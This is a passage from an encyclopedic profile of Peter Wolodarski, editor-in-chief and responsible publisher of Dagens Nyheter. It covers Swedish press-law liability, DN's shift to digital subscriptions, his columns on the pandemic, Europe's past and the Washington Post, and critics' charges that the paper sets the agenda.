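# Peter Wolodarski, editor-in-chief and publisher of Dagens Nyheter

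## How did Wolodarski come to lead Dagens Nyheter?

Peter Wolodarski (born 15 April 1978 in Stockholm) is a Swedish journalist who has been editor-in-chief of the newspaper Dagens Nyheter (DN) since March 2013. He is also its responsible publisher (*ansvarig utgivare*), the one person who, under Swedish press law, decides what the newspaper prints and answers for it in court. He started as a writer on DN's editorial page in 2001 and came to both posts from there.

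Dagens Nyheter (DN) is a Stockholm morning newspaper. Rudolf Wall founded it in December 1864, and the Bonnier family, whose media group also publishes books and magazines, has owned it since 1909. Its editorial page's stated line is "independently liberal", and the paper has had no formal alliance with Sweden's liberal establishment since 1972. It has the largest circulation of the country's morning papers, and many Swedes regard it as the newspaper of record. Politicians and other public figures often publish major opinion articles in DN Debatt, its page for outside contributors.

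### From children's television to the editorial page

Wolodarski began reporting at twelve on *Barnjournalen*, a Swedish television news programme for children. He later studied business at the Stockholm School of Economics. The World Economic Forum's profile *Peter Wolodarski* lists his degree as an MSc in Economics and Business.

In 1999, aged twenty-one, he became an editorial writer at Expressen, a tabloid that also belongs to the Bonnier group, and a host on the television channel TV8 alongside the veteran interviewer Åke Ortmark. He also presented the TV8 programmes *Studio 8* and *Wolodarski*. Editorial writers set out the newspaper's own opinions and work separately from the news desk, and Wolodarski rose through the opinion side. He moved to DN in 2001 and wrote editorials there for the next seven years.

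Wolodarski spent the academic year 2008-09 at Harvard University as a Nieman Fellow, on a programme that brings working journalists there for a year of study. The Harvard Gazette's *Nieman names 28 fellows from U.S. and abroad* (2008) lists his subject as the future of health care, including ways to make publicly funded systems more inventive and efficient. The subject was relevant to Swedish domestic politics, since taxes pay for most health care in Sweden, and it suited an editorial writer with a degree in economics. Some later biographies add that he studied modern Russian history, which is compatible with the Gazette's account because the Gazette announced the fellows' plans in May 2008, before the year had begun.

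It was a bad year for newspapers. Nieman Reports, the foundation's magazine, described how the fellows followed news of layoffs in their own newsrooms and saw one member's newspaper disappear. Martin Baron, then editor of The Boston Globe, warned the fellows in a talk that the most powerful journalism "can be shockingly expensive". DN had similar troubles. Its weekday sales fell by roughly a fifth, from about 363,000 copies in 2005 to about 292,000 in 2010.

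In March 2009 DN made Wolodarski, then thirty, its political editor and head of its editorial board. Biographies give the date as 15 March, during the Harvard academic year, so he was apparently still a fellow there when the newspaper chose him. The political editor runs the editorial page and is responsible for the opinions that DN publishes as its own, but does not oversee the news coverage.

### The appointment of 2013

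The editorship became vacant because DN's parent company, Bonnier AB, was reorganising. It was grouping its businesses into larger areas and chose the heads of these areas from the people already running its companies. For example, the chief executive of the TV4 Group took charge of broadcasting, and the chief executive of the Danish magazine publisher Bonnier Publications took charge of magazines. Gunilla Herlitz, who ran DN, was given a new area called News Sweden, which became Bonnier News. It consisted of four daily newspapers (DN, Expressen, the southern Swedish paper Sydsvenskan and the business daily Dagens industri), a printing group and a web sales company.

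Herlitz had been both editor-in-chief and chief executive of DN since the autumn of 2009. After more than three years in both posts, she gave up the first and kept the second, so someone new took over the journalism while she continued to run the business side. The CEO Magazine's interview *Gunilla Herlitz* connects the change to her added responsibility for the new area. Four newspapers and a printing business left little time for editing one of them. That does not fully explain why she stayed on as DN's chief executive, and Bonnier gave no separate reason for it.

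Bonnier announced its choice in a press release, *Peter Wolodarski recommended as new editor-in-chief for Dagens Nyheter* (2013). The recommendation would go to the annual meeting of AB Dagens Nyheter, the newspaper's company, on 11 February. Wolodarski would report to Herlitz. Jonas Bonnier, the parent company's chief executive, supported the choice, as did a unanimous board. He praised Wolodarski's "exceptional ability to capture the public discourse" and deep knowledge of journalism, and called him the right person to defend and develop the quality of DN's reporting. Wolodarski said that DN had played a leading part in Swedish public debate and would continue to do so while the media industry changed quickly. He credited Herlitz with strengthening the paper journalistically and financially, and said they had worked closely together.

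Press releases always praise new editors, so the praise is weak evidence of how good a candidate Wolodarski was, but better evidence of what the owner wanted. Jonas Bonnier's first point was about public debate, and both DN posts the release listed for Wolodarski were on the editorial page. Herlitz had also studied at the Stockholm School of Economics, but then worked for years as a financial reporter. She became a news editor at Dagens industri around 1999 and was that paper's editor-in-chief and chief executive from 2003 until she moved to DN. In 2013, DN passed from an editor with a background in news and management to Wolodarski, who was thirty-four and had spent his whole career at the paper in opinion.

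Accounts differ on when he started. Bonnier gave the date as 1 March 2013, as did the Nieman Foundation in a notice of 19 February, but some biographies say he formally became editor and responsible publisher on 10 March. The earlier date is better supported, because Bonnier made the appointment and had Herlitz start her own new job on the same day. However, both announcements were made in advance, so neither confirms that the handover happened on 1 March. He may have begun work that day and become the legally responsible publisher on 10 March, since that role involves formally notifying the authorities, but this is a guess.

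### What a responsible publisher is

Editor-in-chief is a job that a company gives to an employee. The office of responsible publisher comes from *The Freedom of the Press Act* (2023), one of Sweden's fundamental laws. (The Act is from 1949. The year 2023 is that of the English text, which uses the term "responsible editor".)

Every periodical must have a responsible publisher, appointed by its owner. The publisher must be a person, not a company or committee, who lives in Sweden and is neither a minor nor bankrupt. The owner must then notify a public authority and enclose a declaration in which the new publisher accepts the appointment. Each issue must carry the publisher's name. In DN, the box of names beside the reporter Hans Rosén's comment on Edward Snowden's disclosures (Rosén, 2013) lists Wolodarski at the top as editor-in-chief and responsible publisher, followed by Herlitz as chief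 executive. Johannes Åman is listed further down as head of the editorial staff, so by then someone else was running the page that Wolodarski had left.

The publisher supervises publication and decides what goes into the paper, so that "nothing may be printed therein against his or her will". Any restriction of this power, including one made by agreement, is void. Under the 2013 arrangement, Wolodarski reported to Herlitz and Herlitz answered to Bonnier, but neither she nor the owner could lawfully order him to print an article or hold one back. The owner appoints the publisher, so an owner who dislikes what a publisher prints can look for another. If the office falls vacant, the owner must appoint a new publisher at once.

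If a periodical commits an offence against the freedom of the press, such as defamation or agitation against a population group, liability falls on whoever was the notified responsible publisher when the issue came out. *The Freedom of the Press Act* treats that person as having known the content and allowed its publication, even if he or she had not read it. Nobody else can be prosecuted or sued for damages over the publication except as the Act provides.

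There are exceptions at the edges:

- A publisher may appoint deputies and hand over the powers to one of them, and a deputy who is acting at the time of publication carries the liability.
- The owner becomes liable if there was no qualified publisher, or if the publisher was a front, someone manifestly unable to exercise the powers of the office.
- Reporters and their sources can still commit offences of their own in a narrow group of cases, among them espionage, the deliberate release of secret documents and the breach of certain duties of confidentiality.

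In an ordinary dispute over an article, none of this applies and the writer cannot be held liable. In a case about liability, the Act forbids anyone to ask who wrote the piece or who supplied the information, and journalists who reveal a source without consent can go to prison for up to a year. This protection of writers and sources works because an injured person can always sue the publisher without finding out who wrote the article.

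To see how the rules fit together, suppose a reporter alleges in a bylined article in DN's print edition that a building contractor bribed a council official. The contractor says this is false and wants to go to court.

1. The contractor's case is against Wolodarski and not against the reporter, although the reporter's name is on the article and Wolodarski's is not. If a deputy was acting as publisher that day, the case is against the deputy.
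2. The only public prosecutor for press offences is the Chancellor of Justice, a state official. The contractor does not have to wait for the Chancellor, however, since an injured party may bring charges under the same rules that govern other offences.
3. Wolodarski cannot defend himself by saying that he was travelling and never saw the article. He can argue that it was justifiable to publish the information in the circumstances, and that it was either true or rested on reasonable grounds. He needs both parts. A true statement that there was no good reason to print can still be defamation, and a false one can be lawful if the newspaper had good grounds for it and the matter was one that it could justifiably report.
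4. Unless both sides agree to do without one, a jury of nine decides whether the article was an offence, and at least six must think so. If they do, the judges examine the question again and may still acquit. If fewer than six do, the court has to acquit, and a higher court has no more right to overturn that verdict than the first court had.
5. If the contractor wins, the court may order DN to print the judgment. In deciding the penalty it must consider whether the newspaper had published a proper correction.

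As publisher, Wolodarski bears sole responsibility except for damages, which the contractor can also claim from the newspaper's owner. The reporter does not have to pay any damages.

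## What has he done as editor and executive since 2013?

In the 1990s DN got four-fifths of its revenue from advertising, according to *Swedish newspaper eyes best financial result this century*, a Financial Times article published in The Irish Times in 2020. By 2024 about 80 per cent came from readers and about 20 per cent from advertisers, Lindberg (2025) reports in *Svensk marknad för nyheter*, a survey of the news market for the Swedish media authority. The pressure to change came mostly from outside, as advertisers moved online and gave much of their money to other companies. An online advertisement also usually earns a newspaper less than a print one. Google and Meta now take an estimated 55 per cent of Swedish spending on media advertising.

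### From print to digital subscriptions

DN began its shift from print to digital in 2015, two years after Wolodarski became editor. At that point the paper had "basically no digital subscribers", Martin Jönsson, its head of editorial development, said in a talk summarised in *How Dagens Nyheter pivots to a newsroom culture* (Flueckiger, 2019). The newsroom planned its work around the printed edition, and many articles reached the website only after midnight or the next day. Jönsson said the staff had to learn to work "as if print didn't exist".

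Wolodarski credits a meeting in about 2015 with Michael Moritz, a California venture capitalist. Moritz told him "I can hear you're busy dying" and suggested that DN work closely with Klarna, a Swedish payments company, to make subscribing easier. Wolodarski told the Financial Times in 2020 that Klarna's payment system had been "instrumental in our big growth". Moritz had an interest in the advice because his firm, Sequoia Capital, was a large investor in Klarna. He later praised DN in an article he wrote for the Financial Times, which Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2019) quoted.

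DN built three paywalls, which Digiday's *How Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter halved subscriber churn in 2 years* describes:

- A meter let each reader open three articles a week, and brought in 10 per cent of new subscribers.
- Two or three lifestyle articles a day were for subscribers only from the start. They brought in 30 per cent.
- From early 2017, a third paywall closed articles that had already proved popular.

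Under the third method, DN first published an article free so that people could read it, share it and talk about it. If it had drawn enough traffic after about three hours, software recommended putting it behind the paywall, and an editor made the decision. By late 2019 this method accounted for more than half of new subscriptions, according to Flueckiger.

Keeping subscribers mattered as much as finding them. Churn, the share of subscribers who cancel, fell from around 15 per cent in early 2017 to 7 per cent in late 2019. DN worked with an Israeli company to find about 200 factors that affected churn. For example, someone who had hardly visited the website for 30 days and did not use an iPhone or the electronic edition was very likely to leave. Jönsson said DN could predict who would cancel with 86 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how DN measured it, because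 if 7 per cent of subscribers leave, a forecast that nobody will leave is right 93 per cent of the time.

The new model also led DN to give more weight to reading time and frequent visits than to page views. The paper cut the number of stories by 30 per cent in two years, though it still produced more than 100 a day. Scoops and investigations persuaded the most people to subscribe, followed by long-form and visual journalism. Breaking news sold few subscriptions, but Jönsson thought readers would leave without it.

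### Subscribers, revenue and profit

By late 2019 the total number of subscribers had risen by 26 per cent, although print subscriptions had fallen by 43 per cent. These percentages and the numbers DN gave the following year imply that it began with an estimated 260,000 subscribers, nearly all of them in print. This is consistent with the paper's weekday sales of about 292,000 in 2010.

The table's 2020 figures come from the Financial Times article, and the profit and margin among them are DN's own forecasts. The later revenue and profit figures come from Lindberg. The latest subscriber number comes from a job advertisement Dagens Nyheter published in autumn 2026.

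| | 2020 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about SEK 1.3 billion | SEK 1.34 billion (2024) |
| Operating profit | about SEK 180 million | SEK 183 million (2024) |
| Operating margin | about 13% | 13.7% (2024) |
| Share of revenue from readers | about 77% | about 80% (2024) |
| Subscribers | 352,000 (208,000 digital, 144,000 print) | 420,000 (2026) |

DN's 2020 profit was about 50 per cent higher than the year before, and Wolodarski thought it might be the paper's best result since the 1990s. The paper has stayed profitable since then, but its revenue has hardly grown. Swedish consumer prices rose by more than a fifth between 2020 and 2024, so revenue fell in real terms.

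A likely reason is that digital subscribers pay much less than print subscribers. In 2020 digital-only subscriptions brought in about SEK 200 million of roughly SEK 1 billion in subscription revenue. That is less than SEK 1,000 a year per digital subscriber, compared with more than SEK 5,000 per print subscriber. When a print subscriber left, DN needed five or six new digital ones to replace the revenue, although it saved the cost of paper, printing and delivery.

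The 420,000 figure is harder to compare with earlier numbers. It comes from an advertisement meant to attract applicants, and doesn't separate print from digital. The Bonnier group also now sells DN as part of +Allt, a package of its newspapers and magazines. Roper (2026), in *Bonnier News notches another strong business result*, puts the package's digital subscribers at nearly 500,000 at the end of 2025. DN's total depends heavily on how many of them it counts as its own.

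Bonnier reported that Bonnier News as a whole made a profit before interest, tax and amortisation of SEK 1,080 million in 2025, up from SEK 836 million and the highest in the division's history.

### How much of this was Wolodarski's doing?

In *Wolodarskis jakt på prenumeranter förklarar DN* ("Wolodarski's hunt for subscribers explains DN"), the writer Janerik Larsson (2026) argued that the business model explains much about Wolodarski's DN. He was responding to a critical book about the newspaper by Johan Lundberg. The free-market think tank Timbro published the book, and its online magazine, Smedjan, ran the column. Larsson called Lundberg's criticism justified but thought it failed to mention that Wolodarski had adopted an internationally successful way of running a large newspaper as subscriptions were replacing advertising.

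Larsson believes the model was The New York Times. Its annual revenue fell by more than $500 million between 2006 and 2010, and it introduced a digital paywall in March 2011. In 2012 it earned more from subscriptions than from advertising for the first time, and it now has about 12.8 million subscribers.

Larsson offers the connection as a supposition ("I would think"). The timing fits, since DN began its own change four years after The New York Times introduced its paywall in 2011, but many newspapers were studying the Times in those years. The American paywall was a meter, and DN's meter brought in only a tenth of its new subscribers. When Wolodarski explained the turnaround to the Financial Times, he talked about Moritz and Klarna.

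Larsson's broader point, that the search for subscribers shaped the journalism, has better support. If scoops and investigations sell the most subscriptions, an editor who depends on readers' money has a commercial reason to fund them. But explaining why DN pursues one political question rather than another would also require evidence about which subjects its subscribers pay to read.

DN did well financially compared with similar newspapers. Its margin in 2024 was 13.7 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent at Svenska Dagbladet, the other large Stockholm morning paper, and 3.9 and 1.3 per cent at the tabloids Expressen and Aftonbladet. Bonnier's business daily, Dagens industri, did better, with 17.1 per cent.

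However, Dagens Nyheter's good results under Wolodarski may have other causes. Large national newspapers have an advantage in digital publishing because an extra reader costs them very little and they can draw on a bigger market than local papers. Nordicom (2025), the research centre that produced the survey, reported that the major national companies performed best that year. The paper's owner was also pushing for subscriptions. Anders Eriksson, who became chief executive of Bonnier News in 2016, described a group-wide move "from advertising to subscription" in WAN-IFRA's *Bonnier News eight-year evolution from print silos to a unified digital powerhouse* (2024).

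DN began working on digital subscriptions a year before Eriksson took over, which suggests that the newspaper took the first steps itself. Wolodarski was its editor then, and he says he sought advice and acted on it. The profit figures don't measure his contribution separately from those of Jönsson, the commercial staff and the owner. He seems to have backed the change early and led the newsroom through it, though DN would probably have had to make some version of it under any editor.

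### Decisions in the newsroom

The decision most clearly attributed to Wolodarski was to open DN's website to non-subscribers at various times in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, in return for their email addresses. "In a crisis, there is a mission to be available", he told the Financial Times. He also said that too strict a paywall keeps out people who might subscribe if they could try the paper first.

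About 200,000 people tried it, and 25 to 30 per cent of them then subscribed. That would be 50,000 to 60,000 new subscriptions, but total digital subscriptions grew by only about 35,000 that year, so many other subscribers, new or old, must have cancelled in the same months. Digital revenue still rose by almost half, while advertising revenue fell by 20 to 30 per cent.

DN was also one of the few Swedish newspapers that did not accept government aid during the pandemic. The aid could have added up to SEK 70 million to its results, raising its expected profit by nearly 40 per cent.

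Under Wolodarski the paper has hired more journalists and expanded outside Stockholm. It opened a bureau in Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, and by 2020 had about 215 journalists, over 10 per cent more than two years earlier. It planned to hire ten more full-time reporters as part of a move towards national coverage. By the autumn of 2026 it had newsrooms in Stockholm, Gothenburg, Malmö, Umeå and Luleå. As editor-in-chief he was responsible for this expansion, but whether it was his idea is less clear than it is for free access.

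### Executive and board posts

When Wolodarski became editor in 2013, Gunilla Herlitz remained in charge of DN's business side, but he has since taken on commercial duties too. A speaker biography from the Tech Europe conference lists him as editor-in-chief and business area manager of DN, and as a member of the Bonnier News management team. The World Economic Forum gives him a wider title, Business Area Manager for Bonnier News Consumer. Neither biography dates these appointments. The wider title may be the more recent one, since Roper's description of the group's business areas in March 2026 does not mention a Consumer area.

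Herlitz also combined editorial and commercial duties before 2013. The press law protects a responsible publisher from orders by owners and managers, but it cannot separate the editorial and commercial roles when one person holds both, so Wolodarski has to weigh the commercial interest against the journalistic one himself.

His business area has also expanded abroad. In 2023 Bonnier, through DN's company, bought a majority stake in the firm that publishes Hufvudstadsbladet, the leading Swedish-language newspaper in Finland, and two smaller papers, Västra Nyland and Östnyland. Wolodarski became chairman of the board. Early in 2024 the group added HSS Media, which publishes Vasabladet, Österbottens Tidning and Syd-Österbotten. The market is small, since Swedish speakers make up only about 5 per cent of Finland's population, but DN can offer them Swedish-language journalism it has already paid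 for.

Outside Bonnier, he sits on the supervisory board of Dieter von Holtzbrinck Medien, a German publishing group whose newspapers include the business daily Handelsblatt. A German supervisory board appoints and oversees a company's managers but does not run its daily business. He is also a member of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. The biographies from the World Economic Forum and Tech Europe list no prizes or honours.

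## What does he argue in his columns?

Wolodarski left the editorial page when he became editor-in-chief but kept writing opinion pieces. He has a signed column in DN's Sunday edition, and British publications have run some of his articles in English. His subjects have included the Covid-19 pandemic, Europe's history and the ownership of newspapers.

Wolodarski speaks for himself in his Sunday column, while DN's unsigned editorials come under the political editor. The distinction is harder for him to maintain than for another columnist, because he is also in charge of the reporters who cover the people and agencies he writes about. Critics including Johan Lundberg, whose book Larsson discussed, allege that opinion shapes DN's news coverage too.

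### The pandemic column of 22 March 2020

On 22 March 2020 Wolodarski called for either tougher measures against Covid-19 or wider testing. AFP quoted the column two days later in *Lockdown can wait* (Medical Xpress, 2020), a report on Sweden's policy. Most of Europe had locked down by then. Sweden had banned gatherings of more than 500 people and advised upper secondary schools and universities to teach online, but primary schools, restaurants and bars stayed open. By 25 March it had over 2,500 confirmed cases and 42 deaths, according to the Warsaw think tank OSW.

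Wolodarski wrote that Sweden could not allow "the human desperation in Wuhan and Bergamo" to happen again at home. Wuhan is the Chinese city where the epidemic began, and Bergamo is the Italian province where the virus had overwhelmed the hospitals that month. He argued that risking the same in Sweden would violate society's most fundamental principle, "that every person has an inherent value".

Hardly anyone in the Swedish debate rejected that principle, and even the officials he was criticising could have agreed with it. They disputed whether Sweden was heading for an outbreak like Bergamo's, and whether stricter rules would prevent one without doing too much harm. The word "gamble" also fits both policies, because nobody in March 2020 knew how many people the virus would kill under voluntary measures or what months of closed schools would do.

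His demand for testing is easier to defend, because it didn't depend on a forecast. The Scandinavian countries were testing only patients with severe symptoms, so confirmed cases were a poor guide to how far the virus had spread. On 24 March Sweden had fewer confirmed cases per person than its neighbours, with 2,272 against 2,566 in Norway and 1,577 in Denmark, which each have about half as many people. More testing would have helped to settle the argument, whichever side was right.

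Two days earlier, DN had already published criticism of the policy in a column by the economist Lars Calmfors, *Folkhälsomyndigheten har fått för stor makt i coronabekämpningen* (2020) ("The Public Health Agency has gained too much power in the fight against corona"). Calmfors described a debate polarised between people who wanted politicians to take more responsibility for weighing the options and people who wanted the expert agencies left to do their work. Anders Lindberg of the tabloid Aftonbladet had written that critics were undermining trust in the authorities during a crisis, and Johan von Schreeb, a professor of disaster medicine, had called such criticism *kunskapsförakt*, "contempt for knowledge".

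### The agency's case

The Public Health Agency's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, announced on 12 March that Sweden would try to slow the epidemic rather than stop it, according to *Public Policy and the Swedish Model*, a chapter from the Stockholm School of Economics. The agency held that drastic measures did not work well enough to justify their effect on society. It wanted the elderly, rather than children, to stay at home. Tegnell argued that people would have to live with the rules for a long time, and that closing schools would keep nurses and doctors at home with their children.

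The government deferred to the agency. Lena Hallengren, the health minister, said it would act as soon as the agency asked, and snapped her fingers to show how quickly.

The agency was reluctant to give a fatality rate for the virus, but Johan Giesecke, a former state epidemiologist, repeatedly predicted that it would kill 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of those infected. Researchers at Imperial College London assumed about 0.9 per cent for Britain. If six in ten of Sweden's 10.3 million people had caught the virus, Giesecke's rate would have meant about 6,000 to 12,000 deaths and Imperial's about 56,000.

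Giesecke's forecast applied only if the health service had enough capacity. Bergamo's did not, so the forecast was no reason to dismiss Wolodarski's fear. The forecast also proved too low. In June 2020 the agency itself estimated a fatality rate of about 0.6 per cent in Stockholm.

### How the column looks in hindsight

Swedish hospitals came under heavy strain in the spring of 2020 but were not overwhelmed as Bergamo's had been. They roughly doubled their intensive care places, and a field hospital in a Stockholm exhibition centre closed without treating a patient. Many of the deaths happened in care homes. The Corona Commission, the official inquiry into Sweden's handling of the pandemic, concluded in December 2020 that the country had failed to protect its elderly.

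The Commission's final report, from February 2022, partly supports each side. The Commission judged that Sweden was fundamentally right to rely on advice and voluntary compliance, which let people keep more of their freedom than in many other countries. It was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns were necessary. But it found that Sweden should have taken stricter measures in February and March 2020, partly because the country had no adequate plan for protecting older people. It criticised the government for depending too much on the agency's assessments, which was close to Calmfors's complaint. It had already criticised the slow start to large-scale testing.

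Wolodarski had asked for either tougher measures or more testing in the weeks when, according to the Commission, Sweden should have done more. The Commission's findings support him on timing and testing, but they give less support to the idea that Sweden's whole approach violated a fundamental principle.

Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, depend on the period measured. In 2020 Sweden had nearly 8 per cent more deaths than its recent average, according to Eurostat data that Reuters compiled. Denmark and Finland had between 1 and 2 per cent more, Norway had no excess, and Spain had about 18 per cent more. The title of Mikael Holmström's contribution to the journal issue *Coronapandemin* (2021) calls Sweden the worst in the Nordic region and blames slow and inadequate crisis management for the country having the highest share of deaths.

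Over 2020 to 2022 as a whole, however, Sweden's excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. Its Nordic neighbours had more of their excess deaths later, and some of the frail people who died in Sweden in 2020 would probably have died within a few years anyway. How much the neighbours' early restrictions achieved depends partly on the value of an extra year or two of life for an old person. Wolodarski's principle rules out dismissing those years because the person was old or ill, but it gives no way to weigh them against the harm that restrictions do to others, as the authorities had to.

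Wolodarski later wrote a column about DN's pages of death notices. The notices suit his argument because each is about one person, though relatives place them whatever the cause of death. They can show readers what a loss means, but not how many people the virus killed or which policy would have saved them.

### His grandmother and Europe's past

In March 2018 Wolodarski published an article in The Guardian titled *Europe's past matters today. My grandma's survival story tells us why*. He supports that claim with the life story of his maternal grandmother, Lusia.

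She was born in Równe, Poland (now Rivne, Ukraine), where her family had gone from Kiev after the Russian revolution. She survived the Nazi occupation in Warsaw. In 1968 the Polish state's antisemitic campaign forced her to flee again, this time to Germany.

The argument rests mainly on the events of 1968, which show that persecution could return after Nazi Germany's defeat and under a different government. Poland's communist government turned on its Jewish citizens only 23 years after the war, in a country where the Germans had murdered some three million Jews. The government presented the campaign as a fight against "Zionists" after the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, and about 13,000 people of Jewish origin left the country over the next few years. Recent memory of the Holocaust did not prevent the campaign. Germany, meanwhile, had changed so much that a survivor could take refuge there.

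The article came out fifty years after the campaign and soon after Poland made it a crime to attribute Nazi crimes to the Polish nation. How a country describes its past was therefore an active political issue in Europe that spring.

One person's life can show that state persecution may return within a generation, under a government with a different ideology. To judge how likely that is today, or which current politicians deserve the comparison, a reader would need more evidence about those politicians and the courts, newspapers and voters that might restrain them.

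### Jeff Bezos and the Washington Post

Wolodarski wrote about a technology billionaire's power over journalism in *Has Jeff Bezos grown tired of free journalism?* (Prospect, 8 June 2024). Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned the Washington Post since 2013. Wolodarski argued that an owner like Bezos must persevere when a newspaper loses money, because it "fulfils a central function in democracy" and is not just any product.

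The occasion was a dispute about Will Lewis, the Post's chief executive and a former executive in Rupert Murdoch's media group. Claimants in a British court had alleged that Lewis was involved in deleting millions of emails after the tabloid phone-hacking scandal, and he denied it. Several outlets reported that he had pressed the Post's executive editor, Sally Buzbee, over its coverage of the allegations, and he denied acting improperly. On 2 June he announced that she was leaving and that former colleagues of his would replace her.

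The Washington Post had lost $77 million in 2023 and reportedly half its readers since 2020. Wolodarski accepted that a newspaper must have its finances in order, but he put part of the blame on its owner, Jeff Bezos, who had allowed large investments to win market share. Such losses hardly affect Bezos's wealth. Wolodarski thought it was a very bad sign if one of the few people who could easily afford to fund independent journalism had tired of it, especially in an election year when Donald Trump was attacking the press.

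The article is weaker on motive. Wolodarski asked whether Lewis wanted to mix money, politics and journalism at the Post. He conceded that there was no evidence of it, but wrote that it was bad enough that serious observers were asking. Their asking did not make the suspicion stronger. Better evidence about the owner came later. In October 2024 Bezos stopped the Post from endorsing a presidential candidate, and in February 2025 he announced that its opinion pages would defend "personal liberties and free markets". But both decisions concerned opinion, and Wolodarski had been writing mainly about interference in the news.

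Swedish press law would have only partly addressed the problem he described, since it would have protected a responsible publisher in Buzbee's position from orders about the coverage but not from dismissal.

The Prospect article is about newspaper ownership and does not discuss AI. No reliable summary of his signed columns on AI from 2025 and 2026 is available outside DN, so any account of his position on AI would be guesswork.

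## What do critics say of the newspaper under him, and what is the reply?

The most sustained criticism of Wolodarski's DN is Johan Lundberg's *Rikslikaren* (2026), which Larsson discussed in his column on subscriptions. A *rikslikare* is the official weight or measure against which a country checks all others, and Lundberg thinks DN became something like that for Swedish opinion. He is an associate professor of literature at Stockholm University and a former editor of the culture magazine Axess. His book is almost 500 pages long and starts in 1964, with particular attention to the years since 2013. The free-market think tank Timbro published it shortly before the general election of September 2026.

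### Lundberg's argument

Larsson quotes the book at length, and Arpi, in *DN och makten att sätta agendan* ("DN and the power to set the agenda"), introduces a podcast interview with its author. Between them they give an argument in five steps:

1. When Wolodarski took over in March 2013, people began to associate DN with "agenda-setting journalism", reporting that aims to decide which questions the public and politicians discuss.
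2. DN's opinions influenced its news, including which picture of Sweden readers saw and what the paper pushed aside.
3. Other national newspapers seldom contradicted it. In the last century DN and Svenska Dagbladet had clearly opposed each other, and Svenska Dagbladet started large debates on subjects such as repressed memories and the guilt of the left. Since 2000 the culture pages have increasingly agreed.
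4. People who merely raised certain questions met accusations of resisting facts and threatening democracy, although many of the questions later proved legitimate.
5. DN's anger at those who would not follow its lead made Swedish society more polarised, and so fed the hatred and threats that the paper said it was worried about.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. If DN's opinions stayed on its opinion pages, the paper was only doing what Swedish newspapers have always done, and its rivals were free to agree with it. The evidence for the third step is mainly about culture pages, where editors expect writers to have opinions, so it doesn't show that news desks thought alike.

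### Agenda-setting before and after 2013

The term comes from media research. In 1972 the American researchers Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published a study of 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the issues the voters called most important with the issues covered most in the media those voters used, and the two rankings were almost the same. They did not study which side the voters took on those issues. Any large newspaper may influence which issues people think important without trying to. Lundberg objects to a newspaper that does this deliberately and with a political direction in mind.

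DN had this reputation before Wolodarski became editor. Hjerpe, in *Det mäktiga maktmedlet* ("The mighty instrument of power"), a student study of DN Debatt from about 2011, called the page agenda-setting for journalism and a forum where everyone wants to be heard but few are let in. Lundberg traces the ambition further back, to Olof Lagercrantz, the poet and critic who edited DN from 1960 to 1975, and thinks Wolodarski is carrying on his legacy. Larsson commented, "perhaps it is so".

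Axess' *Ethical Journalism Without Ethical Journalists* tells a story about Lagercrantz that helps in judging the comparison. In January 1960 he wanted to print an editorial on the Church of Sweden that warned of the ethical consequences of submitting to forces outside oneself. His fellow editor, Sven-Erik Larsson, thought DN should be neutral in religious matters. The chairman, Tor Bonnier, had to arbitrate and sided with Lagercrantz. Lagercrantz clearly believed that a newspaper should take moral positions, but the quarrel was over an editorial, not the news coverage.

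Wolodarski came closer to mixing the two in 2020, when he invited the climate activist Greta Thunberg to edit DN for a day. He announced the plan that November in an opinion article, where he also said he regretted not having taken climate change more seriously, according to Badvertising's *National Newspaper drops high-carbon adverts for fossil fuels, flights & cars*. Thunberg edited the 6 December issue and chose which advertisements it would carry. Badvertising, which campaigns against advertising for polluting products, approved of these decisions.

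The Thunberg issue fits the first part of Lundberg's description well. Wolodarski, as head of the newsroom, had decided that climate change deserved more attention, said so in an opinion article and handed the paper to a climate campaigner. But the influence was not hidden, because every reader knew who had edited the issue and why. Editors must choose some subjects over others, and Wolodarski could point to the scientific evidence that climate change is serious. A critic can reply that the evidence justifies heavy coverage but not giving control of a newspaper to one side in the argument over what to do about climate change.

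Some of DN's most influential reporting in these years was also accurate. In September 2013 its reporter Niklas Orrenius revealed that the police in Skåne, in southern Sweden, kept a register of more than 4,000 Roma, many of them children. Swedish courts later found that the state had discriminated against the eleven people who sued over the register. In November 2017 DN published the accounts of eighteen women who accused a man with close ties to the Swedish Academy of sexual harassment and assault. A court convicted him of rape the following year, and the Academy, which awards the Nobel Prize in Literature, postponed the 2018 prize.

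Both investigations set the agenda, and their subjects, ethnic discrimination and men's abuse of power, are ones a critic might expect DN to pursue eagerly. The reporting held up, but this doesn't refute Lundberg, because a newspaper can get every fact right and still choose its subjects one-sidedly. His case therefore has to rest on what DN left out or played down.

### Which cases belong to Wolodarski's time?

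Arpi's introduction mentions three examples from the book: the "apathetic children", REVA and Gaza. The first began in the early 2000s, long before Wolodarski was editor, when hundreds of children in asylum-seeking families in Sweden stopped speaking, eating and moving, and the country argued about whether they were ill. In 2019 the magazine Filter published interviews with people who said adults had forced them to fake the symptoms as children. The original coverage is not evidence about Wolodarski's editorship, but how DN dealt with the later revelations would be.

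REVA was a project by the police and other authorities to deport people without residence permits more efficiently. It became a national controversy early in 2013, when people in Stockholm reported that the police were stopping passengers in the underground because they looked foreign. On 13 March, DN published the best-known text in the debate, an open letter from the novelist Jonas Hassen Khemiri to the justice minister, Beatrice Ask. He suggested that they swap skins for a day so that she could feel what such checks were like.

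Wolodarski had taken over by then and answered for the letter as responsible publisher, but he had hardly had time to change the paper's direction. The letter was also a signed article in the culture section. To support Lundberg's second step, a critic would have to show that the news desk adopted Khemiri's view of REVA and neglected evidence against it, such as how often the police made unlawful checks.

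An episode from Wolodarski's third year as editor is a better test of whether DN leaves out awkward news. In January 2016 the news site Nyheter Idag accused DN of suppressing information about sexual assaults on girls the previous summer at We Are Sthlm, a youth festival in Stockholm. It alleged that the paper had held back because many of the suspects were young asylum seekers. DN denied this and said it had followed up a tip at the time, but the police had not confirmed it.

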